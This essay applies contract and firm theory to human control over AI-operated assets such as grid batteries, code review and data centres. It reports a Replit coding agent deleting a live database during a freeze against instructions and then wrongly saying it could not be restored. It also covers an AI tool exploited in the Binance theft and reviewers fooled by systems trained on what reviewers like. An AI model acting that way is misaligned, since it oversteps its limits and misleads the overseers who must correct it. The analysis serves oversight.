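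This example uses their formulas, the cost curve above, and a human whose favourite option is worth 90% as much to the organization as the best one. Without an AI, the human always finds an option and the organization gets 90% of the maximum. With an AI that succeeds half the time and has the final say, the human tries half as hard and the organization gets 72.5%. The AI must succeed about 89% of the time before the organization does better than it would with no AI.

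The loss is smaller if the human keeps the final say. For example, if the AI's choice is worth half as much to the human as the human's own favourite, effort falls by only a quarter, and the organization gets 80% of the maximum.

Athey and colleagues conclude that an organization may prefer an AI that is less reliable than it could be, or even one biased towards options its staff dislike, because either can keep staff making an effort. This conclusion is ill-suited to a power grid, and it follows partly from an assumption that the human's pay does not depend on effort. A utility could instead pay its operators to practise taking over, and test whether they can do it.

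The basic model also assumes that the AI either finds the best option or detects that it has found nothing. If a bidding program buys at the price cap because it has high confidence in a wrong forecast, it sends no signal to return the decision to a human. An operator has to notice the mistake first, so the operator's effort, which falls in the model, matters even more than the formulas imply.

*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2017), a set of slides, sketches how authority can move to a machine without anyone assigning it. A person's judgement may worsen as they have to watch more kinds of situation, until the machine effectively decides. Adding a tenth battery to one operator's screen could therefore shift real authority over the first nine to the machine.

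### Access without ownership

In Hart and Moore's theory, an owner has power because the owner can exclude others from an asset. Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argued in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) that access to a critical resource can also give people power, and sometimes motivates them better than ownership does. Someone with access gains power by becoming good at working with the resource, so the reward depends on making the right investment, whereas an owner gets power from legal title alone. Ownership can also discourage specialization, because an owner who adapts an asset to one partner makes it worth less to everybody else.

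Rajan and Zingales (2001), in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, use the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi to illustrate how little power legal ownership can give. When investors tried to cut the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, he left, and key executives and important clients went with him. The shareholders owned the company but not the relationships that made it valuable. Rajan and Zingales think the directors should have acted much earlier, for instance by deciding who met which clients.

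A deployer can make the same mistake with an AI supplier. If only the supplier's engineers work with the control system every day, they will be the ones who know its quirks, and the deployer's staff will learn to call them. The engineers gain this power without any clause transferring it, and the deployer can't recover it just by paying. It has to give its own staff regular access and enough time to become competent. Rajan and Zingales's argument applies less well to the software itself, because a password gives bargaining power to the people who can direct the software rather than to the software.

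### Where to look for control

On an AI-operated asset, access usually runs through a handful of control points. The table gives a practical test for each.

| Control point | What it lets someone do | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials (passwords and access tokens) | Act on the asset, or let an agent act | Revoke the agent's access and time how long it can still act |
| Cryptographic keys | Decrypt data, or authorize transfers and commands | Find every copy, and check whether one person can use a key alone |
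| Update channel | Change how the system behaves | Refuse an update and see whether the asset keeps working |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Run the model without its provider | Start a copy on hardware the deployer controls |
| Logs | Reconstruct what happened, and prove it | Ask someone outside the supplier to explain one past decision |
| Staff who can run the asset by hand | Take over from the software | Hold an unannounced drill on a night shift |

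An administrator can usually cancel a password centrally, but that does not disable a copied key. The owner may have to replace the key and move whatever it protects. Update channels are easy to overlook because they look like maintenance, but a supplier that can install a new version overnight can change every later decision without amending the contract.

Holding the weights protects a deployer if the provider or a government withdraws the model, provided the deployer also has the hardware and skill to run it. Logs don't give anyone the power to act, but without them the person entitled to decide may end up approving whatever the system does. They are safest where neither the agent nor the supplier can edit them. Keeping trained staff preserves the deployer's fallback and therefore its reason to invest.

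### Cooling, code and cryptocurrency

Google's data centres are an early example of infrastructure where operators could override an AI system at the speed it made decisions. In 2018, Google and its sister company DeepMind announced that an AI system was controlling the cooling in several centres. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors and chose settings expected to save energy within safety limits. A local control system checked each instruction, and operators could switch to conventional automation at any time. They therefore had a quick way to use their formal authority, though they could not necessarily tell whether a particular setting was wise. The risk was also limited, because a poor cooling setting seldom does lasting harm within five minutes.

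AI systems now also manage the computing inside such buildings. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), AI agents control part of the computing resources that Google DeepMind uses to develop its next Gemini models. An operator might be able to stop a wasteful job as easily as an operator in 2018 could leave AI control, but could not recover the computing time already used. The operator may also take longer to notice the waste, because a pointless experiment can draw as much power as a useful one.

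With code, the weak point is understanding. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers review all of the AI-written code. AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024 and half by autumn 2025. Google DeepMind's October 2026 model safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found that AI was automating some parts of the laboratory's AI research and development, but humans remained involved.

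People can direct and review a code change without any of them understanding the code. A developer may just describe the result she wants and check that the tests pass. That may be enough for a button on a web page, but not for the code that decides when a battery charges. A manager could pick a recent change and ask its reviewer to explain what it does, predict how it might fail and undo it. If the reviewer can't, the AI had real authority over that change, even though a person approved it.

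In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's AI coding agent. He reported that it deleted a live database of more than 1,000 executives and companies during a freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. Lemkin had formal authority and had already used it, but the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the database, but he did. If he had believed the agent, he would have given up his power to reverse the deletion. Replit's chief executive apologized and promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically, which would take away the agent's access rather than rely on an instruction.

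Mistakes are harder to undo when the asset is money. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's account that the thieves used a fake interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools. The AI tool didn't need aims of its own to be dangerous, because the thieves could exploit its access. Binance's contracts and rules gave the thieves no right to decide what happened to the funds, but for a while they controlled the outcome anyway.

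Binance could revoke access but could not undo the theft. It rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials connected with the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes Binance's co-chief executive as saying that the company had replenished 98% of the affected assets, which is different from recovering the stolen coins. A control map that lists who could reverse an action should therefore distinguish between the ability to cancel a transfer and having enough money to cover the loss.

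Other people can influence an agent without breaking in. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms or advertisers whose interests shape an agent while its user believes that nobody else controls it. A map of who can act should therefore include the people who type instructions and anyone who can retrain the agent, alter its standing instructions or choose the information it sees.

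### Telling an error from a lasting shift

Lemkin got his database back, and Binance withdrew the credentials. Both incidents exposed bad arrangements, but neither shows by itself that the people in charge had permanently lost the ability to decide. Permanent loss often happens without an incident. The AI system handles a few more cases each month and the people who used to handle them move on, until the organization can no longer take the work back.

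The growth of AI-written code at Google looks more like a lasting shift, since the share tripled in steps and no single error explains it. But the extent of the shift is uncertain. Google DeepMind's October report found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research. The following month, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in AI's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes agents at OpenAI writing code and running experiments while people set priorities, assess results and decide on deployment. In that account, people have kept formal authority over the important choices, but their real authority depends on how well they can assess the agents'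 results.

Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates. They warn that the count misleads when subordinates stop proposing what they expect a superior to reject. A reviewer may approve 99% of an AI system's changes because the system is excellent, because the reviewer has too little time, or because the system learned in training what reviewers like. One way to tell is to add a few changes with known faults to the queue, in a test environment, and count how many the reviewer catches. If that number falls from one quarter to the next, or the time needed to take over by hand keeps rising, control is probably moving from the reviewer to the system.

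### A map for the battery

The map below is for the imaginary utility that uses its supplier's AI system to bid its battery into the market. Suppose one operator covers the night shift, two daytime traders can still bid by hand, and the supplier installs updates remotely.

| Decision left open | Who may take it | Who can take it in time | Who would understand it | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
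| Stop charging when the price hits the cap | Utility | AI system; night operator only with an alarm and a working login | Day traders; supplier's engineers | Nobody, for power already bought |
| Switch to manual bidding overnight | Utility | Night operator can stop the software but not bid | Day traders | Utility, with the supplier's help to restart |
| Install a new version of the bidding software | Unclear | Supplier | Supplier's engineers | Supplier; utility only if it kept the old version |
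| Hold the battery nearly full for a more profitable use | Utility, within the warranty | AI system; utility | Utility's battery engineer; warrantor | Utility for future use; nobody for wear already caused |
| Stop charging to keep the grid secure | Market operator | Market operator, if the battery responds | Market operator for the grid; utility for the battery | Market operator |

The utility has the right to stop charging at the cap, but using that right at night depends on an alarm, a login and an operator who may not know whether stopping is wise. A stop control that works without the supplier's software would help with the alarm and the login, but the operator would still need to know when to use it and who will bid once the software is off.

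The supplier understands updates and can install and reverse them, but nobody has settled who may approve them. An update could also change how the software behaves at the cap, so the supplier may have more influence over the decision there than that decision's row suggests. The utility should settle who approves updates early, even though no update has caused trouble yet.

Some entries are guesses until somebody tests them. On a quiet night, with the traders standing by, the utility could ask the operator to stop the software without calling the supplier, and time how long a person takes to start bidding.

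## Closing the gap with better contract terms

In the worked example, ownership affected investment only because no contract could require the parties to invest. If the utility and its supplier could write terms that protected what each spends, ownership of the battery would matter much less. They should therefore look for such terms before they negotiate over control.

### Contracts for things nobody can describe yet

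Suppose the utility wants its supplier to develop a better way of running the battery in freak weather, but neither can describe the method in advance. They could set a price today and agree that, once the supplier has a method and describes it, the utility may adopt it at that price or decline and pay nothing. Maskin and Tirole (1999) use a contract like this in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* to show that people can trade something they cannot yet describe, provided they know what the right method would be worth. If the price equals that value, the supplier has every reason to find the method, and a payment at signing can divide the gains however the parties like.

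Maskin and Tirole thought that two assumptions in economists' models of incomplete contracts fit together badly. People in the models cannot describe future events, yet they can work out what each investment is likely to earn them. Anyone who can do that can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details later. Maskin and Tirole proved that, under conditions nearly all of these models satisfy, people lose nothing by being unable to describe events, provided they can commit not to renegotiate.

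The hard part is getting honest reports about facts that a court cannot check. Hart uses the coal mine to explain Maskin and Tirole's solution. Suppose the contract pays the mine's manager more when low-ash coal costs more to dig, but covers only part of the difference, so that she gains from any saving she finds. The true cost is $40 a tonne, and both sides know it, but she is tempted to report $60 to be paid more.

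The power plant can accept her figure or challenge it by naming a lower one, say $40. If it challenges, she pays a large fine to a third party and must then decide whether to supply coal at $50, halfway between the two figures. At a true cost of $40 she earns $10 a tonne by supplying, so she supplies. This shows that she lied, because she would have lost money at a cost of $60, so the plant collects the fine. If her cost really were $60, she would refuse to supply and the plant would have to pay a fine for its false challenge. Foreseeing this, she reports the truth and the plant accepts it. She gets the same share of any saving as she would if she owned the mine and could sell the coal elsewhere, so there is no need to give her ownership of the mine.

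These methods cannot reveal every kind of fact. In one of Maskin and Tirole's examples, a worker's widget comes out blue if he made an effort and red if he did not, but nobody foresaw this and nobody cares about the colour. A contract that mentioned colour could have rewarded effort. Without such a clause, the colour doesn't affect anyone's later choices, so no game of challenges and fines can reveal it. An AI supplier's testing can raise the same problem. A harmless update is worth the same to the utility whether the supplier tested it carefully or was lucky, so a utility that wants to reward testing has to specify the tests in advance.

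### Renegotiation and doubt

Hart said in 2016 that he knew of no company that had used such a mechanism. One possible reason is that the parties can renegotiate. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) illustrates this with a researcher who may invent something for a client. Suppose the invention would be worth 100 and the contract promises 80 if the client accepts it. The client can reject it as if it were useless and then renegotiate. If they split the gains evenly, the client pays 50. A contract price of 30 fails too, because the researcher can submit something worthless, wait for the rejection and then negotiate a price of 50 for the real invention. Cleverer contracts can give the researcher any share up to half, but no more. If the researcher ought to have more than half, the parties do no better with a contract than without one.

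Tirole also describes Ilya Segal's 1999 result about two parties who will trade one of many possible goods. Only one will turn out to be right, and the others will be useless or needlessly expensive. A contract can bring about the ideal investments if the parties cannot renegotiate, but if they can, it becomes almost worthless as the number of possible goods grows. Hart and Moore reached a similar conclusion in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), their reply to Maskin and Tirole.

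These results make ownership important again, but they assume that both parties are indifferent to risk, cannot use a third party, and can always renegotiate at the end. Hart considered these assumptions strong and was not comfortable with them. Maskin and Tirole show, for example, that if at least one party dislikes risk, a fine of random size can replace the third party. The parties can design the fine so that it is a heavy burden for whoever has to pay it and worth nothing to whoever would receive it.

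Hart cites a different objection from a 2012 paper by Philippe Aghion and co-authors, which found that the mechanisms can fail once each side has small doubts about what the other knows. For example, the power plant may be almost certain that the coal costs $40 when the manager reports $60. If managers always told the truth under this contract, her report would be good evidence that the plant's own figure was wrong, so the plant would hesitate to risk the fine. But a manager who expects the plant to hesitate has a reason to lie.

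With AI-operated assets, the doubts may be large, because often only the provider knows why its system acted or what it would cost to change it. A utility should therefore be wary of terms that require it to prove the provider's costs or motives. Under the simpler contract, the utility either adopts a described method or declines, so it has to judge only what the method is worth to its own business.

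Hart eventually gave up the assumption that people are fully rational to explain why they don't use such contracts. He didn't blame judges for failing to understand the contracts, because he thought enough judges were clever and would have learned to enforce them if they worked. His explanation raises the question of whether AI agents, which may calculate more consistently than people, could use contract terms that people do not.

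### Whether AI can complete contracts

AI might also help by making contracts cheaper to write. Rinehart (2025) makes this argument in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, using a model by the economists Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry. The model separates the cost of drafting a contract from the cost of proving later what happened. In the model, even tiny drafting costs make it best to leave a contract vague, because each new level of performance must be distinguished from all the others. The number of distinctions grows with the square of the number of levels, while each extra level improves fewer decisions than the last. The cost of proof doesn't have this effect, because the parties pay only to prove what actually happened. If AI makes drafting almost free, contracts should become much more precise.

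A rough calculation shows how much AI could reduce both drafting costs and losses from imprecise terms. Suppose a contract with n levels costs kn² to draft and leaves a loss of L/n² from imprecision. With k = 1 and L = 10,000, the total is lowest at 10 levels, where the drafting cost and the remaining loss are 100 each. If AI cuts k to one ten-thousandth, the best contract has 100 levels, and the drafting cost and remaining loss each fall to 1.

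But AI can also multiply the situations a contract must cover. An agent may act thousands of times a day, deal with other companies' agents, and behave differently after an update. If this makes L a hundred times larger, the best contract has about 316 levels and leaves a loss of 10, which is more than 1 but still much less than the original 100. In this example, contracts leave a smaller loss than before as long as AI cuts drafting costs by a larger factor than it raises L.

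The calculation overstates how much AI helps, because it assumes that the parties know what to measure and only have to decide how precisely to measure it. An AI system that helped to draft the battery contract would probably have asked what to do at the price cap, since the cap is in the market's rules. It is less likely to have foreseen how a model released two years later would behave there. A precise clause is also of little use if nobody can prove that it was breached. Rinehart doubts that logs, model weights or an AI system's own explanations will satisfy courts, and notes that every US state restricts non-lawyers from drafting legal documents for others. AI will probably close many of the gaps that a patient lawyer could have closed, but fewer of those caused by missing evidence or by the AI systems themselves.

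Lower drafting costs also do not prevent renegotiation. If the parties can renegotiate a long and precise contract as easily as a short one, they may still be afraid to invest.

### Hold-up between people and between AI agents

Two experiments tested how much the possibility of renegotiation matters. Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz published the first, with human subjects, in 2011. In October 2026, Junwei Yao and colleagues repeated its main conditions with AI agents in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*. The earlier example about adapting a product to one customer comes from this paper. In its main study, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played 1,440 games.

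The games use the numbers from the earlier example. Adapting a unit costs the seller 8 and raises its value to the buyer from 10 to 22. These amounts are in thousands of dollars for the agents and in euros for the people. The unit is worth nothing to anyone else. Both parties can see whether the seller has adapted it, but no court can. If either party declines to take part or to sign the contract on offer, both get nothing. The table shows how often both parties took part and the seller adapted the unit.

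| Contract | What happens after the seller decides | Predicted investment | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Buyer names a price, seller accepts or rejects | None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price | Sale goes through at 15 | None | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option | Buyer may buy at 15, otherwise no sale ever | Always | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | Buyer may buy at 15 or offer another price | None | 67.2% | 0% |

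The predictions come from working backwards from the last move. Without a contract, the seller faces the same hold-up as in the earlier example. Once the seller has spent the 8, the buyer can offer next to nothing, so the seller does not adapt. Under the fixed price, the seller receives 15 whether or not it adapts, so it doesn't adapt and saves the 8. The buyer would then pay 15 for a unit worth 10, so it refuses to sign.

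Under the plain option, the buyer will pay 15 for a unit worth 22 but not for one worth 10, so the seller must adapt to make the sale, and earns 15 − 8 = 7. Under the renegotiable option, the buyer can let the option lapse and offer 1 whether or not the seller has adapted, so once again adapting costs the seller 8 without raising the price.

The agents behaved as predicted in every game, but the people came close to the prediction only under the plain option. In theory, the renegotiable option is no better than having no contract, yet people invested much more often with it.

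Hoppe and Schmitz argued that ordinary kindness or fairness could not explain the difference, because a buyer who cares about the seller's payoff is free to choose a generous price with or without a contract. They suggested that the contract had become a reference point for what each side feels entitled to. Once the contract has mentioned 15, a buyer may feel mean offering 1, and a seller may be angry enough to refuse it.

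Hart and Moore proposed this view of contracts in 2008. In an example from a Japanese textbook supplement published by Yuhikaku, a seller who thinks the price is unfairly low deliberately delivers worse goods. The loss then comes after the bargaining as well as before it, unlike in the basic ownership model. If such resentment causes large enough losses, a fixed price can be better than one that adjusts to events.

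Yao and colleagues checked for this effect by telling some agents that 15 was a commonly quoted but non-binding price. No seller adapted. Under these rules, a non-binding price had no effect on investment, though this does not show that language models are immune to suggestion in general.

### How far the agents' results can be trusted

Since no seller adapted under the renegotiable option, the games provided no evidence of how a buyer would treat one who did. Yao and colleagues therefore told buyers that the seller had adapted the unit and asked what they would do. No buyer used the option, and none offered more than 1 for a unit worth 22, so the sellers were right not to adapt. With all amounts tripled, buyers still offered no more than 1 for a unit worth 66.

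The agents' instructions to maximize profit could have produced the result by themselves. In a further 1,152 games, Yao and colleagues compared the original wording with a version without that instruction. They also stopped asking sellers to estimate their revenue before deciding, since the question might have prompted the calculation. Sellers still always adapted under the plain option and never did under the renegotiable one or without a contract. One of the two wordings still described the payoffs as profit, so some of the hint remained, but the results were the same under both.

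The agents could also have been reciting the textbook answer that options protect investment. To test this, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that adapting no longer made sense. In one game, the option price was 10 and the unit was worth 14 even without adaptation, so the buyer would buy it either way and adapting would only add a cost. None of the 48 sellers in games of this type adapted.

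In other games, adapting would secure the sale but cost more than the option price, for example 30 against 21. Sol never signed such a contract as the seller, so only nine games, all with Opus selling, reached the decision. Opus did not adapt in any of those either. The evidence that the agents followed the payoffs is good for games where the option price was low, but thinner for games where adapting would lose money.

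The experiment also left out much of what protects investment in business. Each pair met only once, so a buyer who exploited a seller lost no future trade or reputation. The rules stated every payoff exactly, whereas a real supplier has to guess what its work will be worth to the customer. The main results come from only two models, and Opus never played against itself. The human figures come from a different laboratory set-up with 53 to 64 pairs per contract, so the exact differences between people and agents mean little. A company would still be unwise to assume that an agent will honour the spirit of a contract when the terms allow it to do otherwise.

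### Setting the option price

The plain option works only if its price is in the right range. Call the price K. The buyer must want the adapted unit, so K must be below 22. The buyer must not want the unadapted unit at that price, or the seller could make the sale without adapting, so K must be above 10. The seller must also recover the cost of adapting, so K must be above 8. Yao and colleagues state the general condition as

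max(L, c) < K < H,

where L is the value without adaptation, H the value with it, and c the cost of adapting. In their game, any price between 10 and 22 meets the condition.

A real buyer may want a narrower price range. In the experiment, a buyer who refused the option got nothing. Outside the experiment, a buyer without a contract might be able to buy the ordinary unit for almost nothing and gain about 10. Such a buyer would refuse an option at 15, which yields only 22 − 15 = 7. A price between 10 and 12 would leave both sides better off than having no contract. They could also keep the price at 15 if the seller paid the buyer between 3 and 7 at signing.

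Uncertainty about the unit's value is another reason to keep the price low. Suppose the adapted unit has an 80% chance of being worth 24 and a 20% chance of being worth 14, which still averages 22. At a price of 12, the buyer always buys, and the two parties together expect to gain 22 − 8 = 14. At a price of 15, the buyer refuses one time in five and the unit is wasted, so their expected joint gain falls to 0.8 × 24 − 8 = 11.2, only slightly more than the 10 they could have had without adapting. If the value of the ordinary unit is also uncertain, setting the price too low is risky too, because the buyer may want the unit even if the seller has not adapted it.

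If only one side has anything to invest, a simpler remedy is to let that side name the final price. Hart suggests giving the power plant the right to make a last offer that the mine can only accept or reject. Yao and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which the buyer invested and a simple program acted as the seller. When the agent set the price, Opus and Sol chose the best level of investment every time. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, gave up an average of 89 out of a possible 137, mostly by offering far more than the program required. Telling it exactly what the program would accept cut the loss to 37. A deployer that wins the right to name the price should therefore check that its agent can use that right well.

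### When a ban on renegotiation is credible

The plain option protects the seller only if both sides believe the deal ends when the option lapses. Suppose the seller has adapted and the buyer has let the option lapse. A unit worth 22 to the buyer is unused, and trading it at almost any price would make both better off. Both therefore have a reason to ignore the ban on renegotiating. A buyer who expects the seller to give in will let the option lapse on purpose.

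Maskin and Tirole suggest registering the contract publicly and carrying it out in front of an arbitrator. The contract could also say that a party who produces evidence of a second, secret contract collects a large penalty from the other. Each would then be afraid to sign one, because the other could profit by reporting it. Hart pointed out to them that the parties could still trade through a middleman with whom neither has broken an agreement. A ban on all dealings with outsiders would stop that but also block legitimate trade, so Maskin and Tirole would impose it only as punishment after a party had departed from the agreed procedure.

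It is also unclear whether courts would enforce such a ban. Tirole presents the disagreement as a dialogue between two theorists and does not take a side. One expects judges to allow any new deal that both parties want, partly because judges could not tell it from an unrelated trade that nobody had foreseen. The other replies that courts already imprison people even when nobody gains from it afterwards, because the threat has to be believable beforehand.

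A utility and its software supplier could easily evade a ban on renegotiation, because they probably also have a maintenance agreement and a list of planned upgrades, and could hide a new price in either. A ban is more believable if the parties have no other business together, if a regulator has to approve any new contract between them, or if the buyer has another supplier ready and so loses little by walking away. Some trades also have natural deadlines. If an option covers a battery's output during one evening peak, nobody can revive it the next morning.

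A strict ban on using software after its option lapses could be dangerous for critical infrastructure, because that software might be the only one able to keep a battery running safely in a storm. An exception for emergencies would be sensible, but a buyer might then let the option lapse and declare an emergency to get better terms. The contract could prevent this by letting the market operator decide whether there is an emergency, and by setting the emergency price in advance at no less than the option price.

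### Secure computing as commitment

Another kind of commitment is possible for code and ideas. An inventor usually has to explain an idea to sell it, but once a buyer has heard the explanation, they may no longer need to pay. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting AI agents negotiate inside a trusted execution environment. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes this as an isolated part of a computer that keeps data encrypted except during computation, which protects the data even if the operating system is compromised.

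The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget, and the seller gives its agent the idea. Inside the secure environment, the seller's agent reveals the idea, the buyer's agent judges it, and they bargain. If both accept, the program releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either refuses, the program deletes everything, including the conversation. This erases what the buyer's agent learned about the idea, which a human negotiator could not forget on request.

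Suppose the inventor could make 40 from the idea alone, while the inventor and buyer together could make 100. In the model of Stephenson and colleagues, an inventor without protection reveals nothing and earns 40, and the buyer gets nothing. With protection, their agents split the extra 60 evenly, so the inventor gets 70 and the buyer 30. The arrangement can still work when the agents make mistakes, because the budget limits overpayment and the inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low.

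The environment itself can be broken into, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among several providers' machines, so that at least k of them would have to collude to read it. If each break-in has an independent chance p of detection and each provider would pay a penalty C, the arrangement can protect a secret worth up to

kC × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ.

With three providers, a penalty of $1 million each and a 50% chance of detection, the limit is $21 million. At a 10% chance, the limit drops to about $1.1 million. A flaw shared by all three machines could lower it further, because detection would no longer be independent across them. Inventors whose ideas are worth more than the limit would have to hold part of them back. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers the same technology for monitoring AI systems and finds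 it unclear whether its security assumptions are acceptable.

The arrangement also solves only part of the hold-up problem. It stops a buyer from taking an idea without paying, but the inventor has already spent money developing it. As in the earlier example of a product adapted to one customer, an even split may not cover that spending, even if the two sides can bargain securely. For software, the same technology might make a plain option more believable. The supplier could build the adapted version inside the environment, and the program could erase it if the customer let the option lapse. Neither party could be allowed to switch off the deletion, and the supplier might still be able to rebuild the adapted version.

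AI agents may also fail to use the protection. Bottazzi and Park (2026) studied this in *Security awareness in LLM agents* after language models playing the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate in protected conversations. They asked ten models to answer a buyer's questions about an invention and had another model score how much they revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

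| What the seller's agent learned | Average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation is not protected | 0.30 |
| The conversation is protected | 0.45 |
| It is protected, and a security check passed | 0.47 |
| It is protected, but a security check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed check. A passed check had mixed effects. Compared with being told only that the conversation was protected, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 0.40 and lowered GPT-4o's by 0.53. The models also revealed more when merely told they were protected, which a dishonest buyer could exploit. Bottazzi and Park ran the test outside a real secure environment, and newer models may do better. But an agent can learn about its surroundings only from the information it is given. A deployer should therefore verify the environment itself before the talks begin, and then tell its agent what it may reveal.

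Erasing information offers no such protection for infrastructure. If talks over a battery fail, the battery is still connected to the grid, and somebody has to decide whether it charges.

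## Choosing between central and local control in an organization

A utility could leave decisions to an engineer at the battery or a trader at headquarters. Suppose it has ten batteries, each with a site manager who knows how that battery ages, when the local network gets congested and which alarms can be ignored. Headquarters can watch all ten at once but knows each one less well.

In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument for local control while attacking the central planning of whole economies. He argued that much of the knowledge behind good decisions belongs to a particular time and place, and that no planner could collect it fast enough, so the people who have it should decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what remains of this argument if AI can record local knowledge and process it centrally. To answer, they extend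 the two-party ownership model to a headquarters and several local managers.

A café manager in a franchise may own the ovens, but a manager employed by a single company has only as much control as headquarters lets her keep. The model's results for local ownership therefore apply to a site manager only if headquarters can't freely take back her right to decide.

### Two sites and a headquarters

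In the simplest version, two managers and a headquarters each invest, for instance by learning how a site behaves, and then bargain as the two parties did. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds when it arrives, taken over all the orders in which the parties could arrive. The managers can work together only through headquarters.

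Headquarters and two managers can arrive in six orders. In three of them, a given manager arrives before headquarters and works alone. In one, she joins headquarters before the other manager arrives, and in the remaining two, she arrives last. Her reward for one more unit of investment is therefore half of what the unit adds when she is alone, plus a sixth of what it adds with only headquarters present, plus a third of what it adds with everyone present.

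Call this last amount G, and let v be what the unit adds when she and headquarters have only her own site to work with. Two more numbers describe the choice:

- α is the share of v that she can realize without headquarters.
- λ is the coordination gain. If headquarters controls both sites and can run them together, the unit adds λv instead of v.

With batteries, λ might exceed 1 because headquarters can hold one battery in reserve while the other sells.

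If the managers own their sites, the manager's reward per unit is

G/3 + v/6 + αv/2.

If headquarters owns both sites, she can earn nothing alone, but the coordination gain raises the middle term:

G/3 + λv/6.

Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the sites as when it doesn't, because owning them lets it use them even if talks with a manager fail. Everyone in the model invests too little, so an arrangement that strengthens everyone's incentive to invest creates more value.

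For example, suppose v is 6, α is 0.2 and λ is 1.5. The manager earns 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 per unit as owner and 1.5 if headquarters owns the sites, not counting the G/3 she gets either way. Central ownership would motivate her better only if λ were above 1.6. If she could realize none of the value alone, any coordination gain would be enough, but if she could realize 60% of it, λ would have to exceed 2.8.

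The condition is sufficient for central ownership to be better, but not necessary. At a λ of 1.5, the managers invest slightly less under central ownership, but headquarters invests more, perhaps in a forecasting system for the whole fleet. If that system is valuable enough, central ownership is still better. Showing that λ is below 1 + 3α is therefore not enough to justify local control.

### When knowledge can and cannot move

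So far, headquarters could run a site without its manager, but Hayek's argument depends on cases where it can't. Suppose each battery is worthless without its manager's knowledge, which she cannot pass on. If headquarters owns both batteries but has reached agreement with only one manager, the other battery is useless to it, so there is nothing to coordinate. The manager's reward under central ownership falls to G/3 + v/6. As owner, she would still get the extra αv/2.

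In the example, the manager now earns 1.6 if she owns the battery and 1 if she doesn't, while headquarters has the same incentive either way. Local ownership is better as long as she can achieve anything alone. This follows the rule that complementary assets should have the same owner. The manager's knowledge has to stay with her, so she should own the battery too.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI makes much of this knowledge movable. It can turn old paper records into searchable data, learn an expert's habits from recordings of their work, and find patterns that no person had noticed. For a battery manager, the logs show each time she overrode the bidding software, and her notes and calls may record her reasons. If we leave aside who has rights over those data, a model that learned enough from them would let headquarters run the battery without her. Headquarters could then hold both the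 battery and the knowledge, and central ownership would again be better whenever λ exceeds 1 + 3α.

Knowledge of rare situations is harder to codify than knowledge of common ones because there are fewer examples to learn from. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this limit but expect it to shrink as AI improves. The limit matters for a battery because a large part of a year's profit or loss may come from a few unusual evenings, like the one when the price hit the cap. A record that can be used to predict the manager's choices on 360 days of the year may still lack her most valuable knowledge.

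### How many sites headquarters can follow

Hayek also doubted that any single mind could handle so much information, even if it all arrived. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent this limit by letting headquarters own N sites but process information from only K of them. A site whose information headquarters cannot process brings no coordination gain, and its manager earns nothing from dealing with headquarters unless the whole organization is present.

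With N sites, the Shapley value still gives a weight of one half to what a manager can do alone. The weight on working with headquarters but without the full organization is (N − 1)/(2(N + 1)). Adding up the incentives of all the managers, central ownership provides more in total when

Kλ(N − 1)/(2(N + 1)) > N[(N − 1)/(2(N + 1)) + α/2],

or, after rearranging,

λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten sites and an α of 0.2, the expression in the last bracket is about 1.24. λ must exceed 2.49 if headquarters can process five sites, but only 1.24 if AI lets it process all ten. The table gives the required λ for ten sites.

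| Share managers can realize alone (α) | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 6.22 | 2.49 | 1.24 |
| 0.6 | 8.67 | 3.47 | 1.73 |

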